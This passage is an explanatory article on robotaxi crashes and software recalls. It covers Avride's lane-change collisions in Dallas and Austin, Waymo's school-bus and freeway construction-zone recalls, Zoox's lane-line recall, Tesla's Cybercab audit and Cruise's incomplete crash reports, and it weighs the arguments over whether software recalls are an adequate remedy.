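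In two more Dallas crashes, another driver changed lanes into the Avride car's path. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14974* (2026) describes a car cutting across two lanes in May. In April, an Avride car had just moved into the middle lane to pass a parked work truck when a pickup began to enter the same lane from the other side, according to *Report 31101-14925* (2026). Avride describes its own lane change as successful but doesn't say how long the car had been in the lane.

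The fifth crash happened in Austin in June, when an SUV that had been waiting to leave a parking lot drove into the side of an Avride car that was going 21 mph. The operator tried to avoid the collision but couldn't, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15501* (2026). This crash closely resembles one of the 16 crashes, in which an SUV pulled out of an Austin parking lot in March.

Avride's cars also still had trouble with doors. In June, one was approaching a parked car in Dallas when someone opened the driver's door into the road. The Avride car kept going straight, and its left mirror touched the door at 4 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15477* (2026). Neither vehicle was damaged. Unlike the pickup's door in December, this one was not already open, but a car going 4 mph can stop in about nine inches if it brakes hard, so even a short warning should have been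 enough. Avride's account doesn't give the car's distance from the door when it opened.

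## How have federal investigations of other robotaxis ended?

Federal scrutiny of a robotaxi company usually leads to a software recall, but the recall doesn't always end the problem. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after the company announced fixes. The table compares Avride's case with six others and shows the time from the first known incident to the recall.

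| Case | What prompted it | Time to recall | Vehicles | Did the remedy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023: dragged a pedestrian | One serious crash | About 5 weeks | 950 | Hardly tested, because driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo, 2025: passed school buses | Television report | 10 weeks | 3,067 | In doubt: violations continued |
| Zoox, 2025: crossed lane lines | Zoox's own monitoring | 16 weeks | 332 | Not known |
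| Waymo, April 2026: flooded roads | One car drove into floodwater | 4 days | 3,791 | No final fix when recalled |
| Waymo, June 2026: freeway construction zones | 13 cars entered them | 8 weeks | 3,871 | No: cars entered closed lanes again |
| Waymo, November 2026: closed freeway lanes | 11 more cars entered them | Within 7 weeks | 4,488 | No final fix when recalled |
| Avride, August 2026: unsafe lane changes | Crash reports | About 8 months | 223 | In doubt: a similar crash in April |

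NHTSA began investigating Waymo in May 2024 over collisions with gates, chains and other obstacles, and closed the case in July 2025 after the company issued recalls. One recall covered 1,212 cars with software older than a November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo filed it six months after that release, so it was recalling software it had already replaced, as Avride later did.

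### Waymo and the school buses

Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* that an Atlanta television station, WXIA-TV, aired video in September 2025 of a driverless Waymo passing a stopped school bus. The car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus. Then it drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm.

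ODI opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17 with only this one incident on file. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, so ODI thought there had very likely been others, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo later traced the fault to a software update dated August 20, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars are designed not to hold up "priority vehicles", including school buses. After the update, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on September 22.

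Waymo's engineers found the cause of the fault in October, and the company installed a fix on all the affected cars between November 5 and 17. On December 2, its Safety Board decided to issue a recall after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected to the fault and no collisions.

Waymo said the update was sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). School districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides during pickup and dropoff hours.

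Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin district had documented 23 violations by late January using cameras on its buses, and that a spokesperson said some came after the recall. The NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23.

One of those violations happened on the morning of January 12, when an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus on the other side of an Austin street. The car prompted a remote agent in Michigan to say whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

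The December recall may have worked as designed in this case. It was meant to stop the software from deciding that the car was blocking a bus, and here the car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer. But the result was just as dangerous for a child crossing the street, even if the company had fixed the cause it identified.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query replaced the preliminary evaluation, which had lasted almost 13 months.

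That finding is weaker evidence against Waymo's update than it sounds. Schools were open for about nine weeks between mid-September and November 17, 2025, and for roughly 35 weeks between then and the start of the query. If the update had changed nothing, about 80% of the incidents would have come after it. If the share was 60%, weekly incidents fell by about 60%. The drop would be smaller if NHTSA stopped counting well before the query began.

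The public can't tell whether Waymo's school bus incidents have fallen, because NHTSA's document marks the total number as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. That suggests improvement, although schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation. Waymo had reported the problem as fixed on every car, so even a large drop in incidents would not mean that the December recall was complete.

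Separately from the school-bus case, NHTSA is investigating a January crash in which a driverless Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries.

### Restricting cars before fixing them

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down but kept going, although the water was too deep to cross. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where they were likely to meet flooding on faster roads. Four days later it decided on a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

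Waymo did not yet have a final software fix. NHTSA recorded the restrictions as an interim remedy and told the company to submit an amended report describing the permanent one. Unlike an update, an interim restriction can protect people even if engineers don't yet understand the fault.

Waymo had more difficulty with freeway construction zones. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In some cases the software had not recognized the construction zone, and in others it had prioritized avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

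Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on June 8 to issue a recall. It began installing new software on June 16, began returning to freeways on June 25 and finished the update by June 29. The update was meant to help cars recognize construction zones, avoid them and slow down if they might already be in one.

Waymos entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6. Waymo released another update on November 6, but three more cars entered a closed stretch a few days later, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on the recall report.

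That last incident may have happened before the November update. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes three Waymos entering a closed part of US Route 101 on November 5, the day before the update. If both accounts describe the same three cars, one date is wrong, and the incident may not be evidence against the update. Either way, the June recall had not solved the problem.

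The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. It called the company's driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, though it kept testing on freeways with trained people at the wheel. It said the California incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

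California did in days what a federal defect investigation can take more than a year to do. The state's regulator can restrict where a company drives before anyone gets hurt. In Texas, a car speeding through a construction zone would meet the DMV's threshold of likely serious injury more easily than Avride's low-speed collisions would.

Waymo filed the federal recall on November 19 and said the next day that it was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Also on November 19, it filed a second recall because its cars might not stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals. The second recall followed a collision at an intersection after something briefly blocked the car's view of an officer. Waymo had finished the update for that problem on November 6. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues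 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, all of Waymo's driverless cars.

Avride could have done the same by having its operators make lane changes themselves until it had tested the updates, but its recall report mentions no such measure.

### Zoox's lane-line recall

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had the fault most similar to Avride's. In December 2025 it recalled the software of 332 vehicles because they sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. Like Avride's fleet, the recalled fleet was small and company-owned, and it included ordinary cars with self-driving equipment and human operators. The recall also covered Zoox's purpose-built driverless robotaxis.

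The case began on August 26, when a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn and stopped partly in front of oncoming traffic. Over the next three months the company searched its driving data and found 62 unnecessary crossings, or about four a week. None led to a collision, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

Zoox attributed the crossings to software that mislabeled double-parked vehicles, could change route unexpectedly, and made poor attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. An update on November 7 fixed only some of the crossings. Zoox kept monitoring, developed a second update and installed it on December 19, three days before it filed the recall.

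Both companies needed more than one update, but Zoox's report is much more informative than Avride's. Zoox gave the number of incidents, described what went wrong and acknowledged that the first update was only a partial fix. Avride's report gives no count of unsafe lane changes and only a vague cause.

Zoox also acted before its cars had hit anyone, while Avride's fault came to light through collisions. Zoox's case shows that a small company can find a fault like this in its own driving data, without waiting for a crash or a request from NHTSA. Zoox's software was not necessarily safer, because cutting across a line near an intersection differs from moving into an occupied lane, and other drivers may have had more room to react.

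Zoox filed its report too soon for it to contain any evidence about whether the second update worked.

### Tesla's certification and Cruise's missing facts

On September 4, 2026, a day after Tesla began offering Cybercab rides in Austin, NHTSA announced an audit of how the company had certified the car. The two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). The audit concerns whether Tesla was entitled to certify that the car meets federal safety standards, rather than a series of crashes.

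Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, is the main example of what happens when a company withholds information. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA. On October 24, California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, citing safety and saying Cruise had misrepresented its technology. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled the software of 950 cars.

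In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for submitting incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

The fines were tiny for Cruise, which had spent billions of dollars. Losing permits and trust did far more damage. Cruise might have been able to defend itself if the only facts had been the other driver's part in the crash and its own prompt software fix.

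There is no public evidence that Avride has hidden a crash, and its reports include details that reflect badly on its software.

### Are software recalls a good remedy?

Supporters of software recalls can point to their speed. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days in November 2025 and 3,871 in 13 days the following June. By contrast, many owners never bring their cars in for an ordinary recall. A robotaxi company can also restrict its whole fleet within hours, as Waymo did after the flood.

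A Waymo spokesperson described the company's two November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Wilkins. Waymo also claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, as Potter noted. If that figure is right, taking every car off the road over a rare fault could lead to more injuries, because some passengers would go back to human drivers.

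In a July 2026 letter about emergency scenes, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison promised developers meetings to hear their "solutions", according to NHTSA. This leaves the design of the fix to the companies, which know their software best. But Morrison also rejected the idea that a car blocking an ambulance is a "minor software anomaly".

Critics argue companies have too much control over the process. A company describes its own defect, chooses the remedy and reports when the work is finished. The Austin school district told federal officials that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", according to GovTech. The district described a Waymo that drove past a stopped bus while a student was still in the road. Waymo kept operating while it worked on the problem, which left students at risk if a fix was incomplete.

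California's DMV similarly found "recurrent incursions" into freeway construction zones that earlier corrective measures had not stopped. Before Waymo's cars return to freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Federal recall law does not require a comparable driving test for an update.

Fast updates can also spread faults, so they are an advantage only if a company tests them well. The August 2025 release that caused the school-bus problem reached most of Waymo's fleet within about a month. Unlike a mechanical defect, which is usually limited to vehicles already built with it, a faulty update can add a new defect to thousands of working cars.

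Software recalls reach every car quickly, as supporters say, but critics are right that this is little evidence that the fix works. Waymo's school-bus and freeway recalls support both points. The best improvement would be to keep the speed but require evidence, such as incidents per million miles before and after an update, along with tests on recordings of the original failures. Where a failure could kill someone, restricting the cars until that evidence exists seems worth the lost business.

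Outside evidence would help too. Austin's school district could challenge Waymo because it had cameras on its buses. Nobody has an equivalent record of Avride's lane changes, and a driver who brakes to let an Avride car in may never report it. If Avride's updates had fixed only part of the problem, outsiders would probably find out from another collision.
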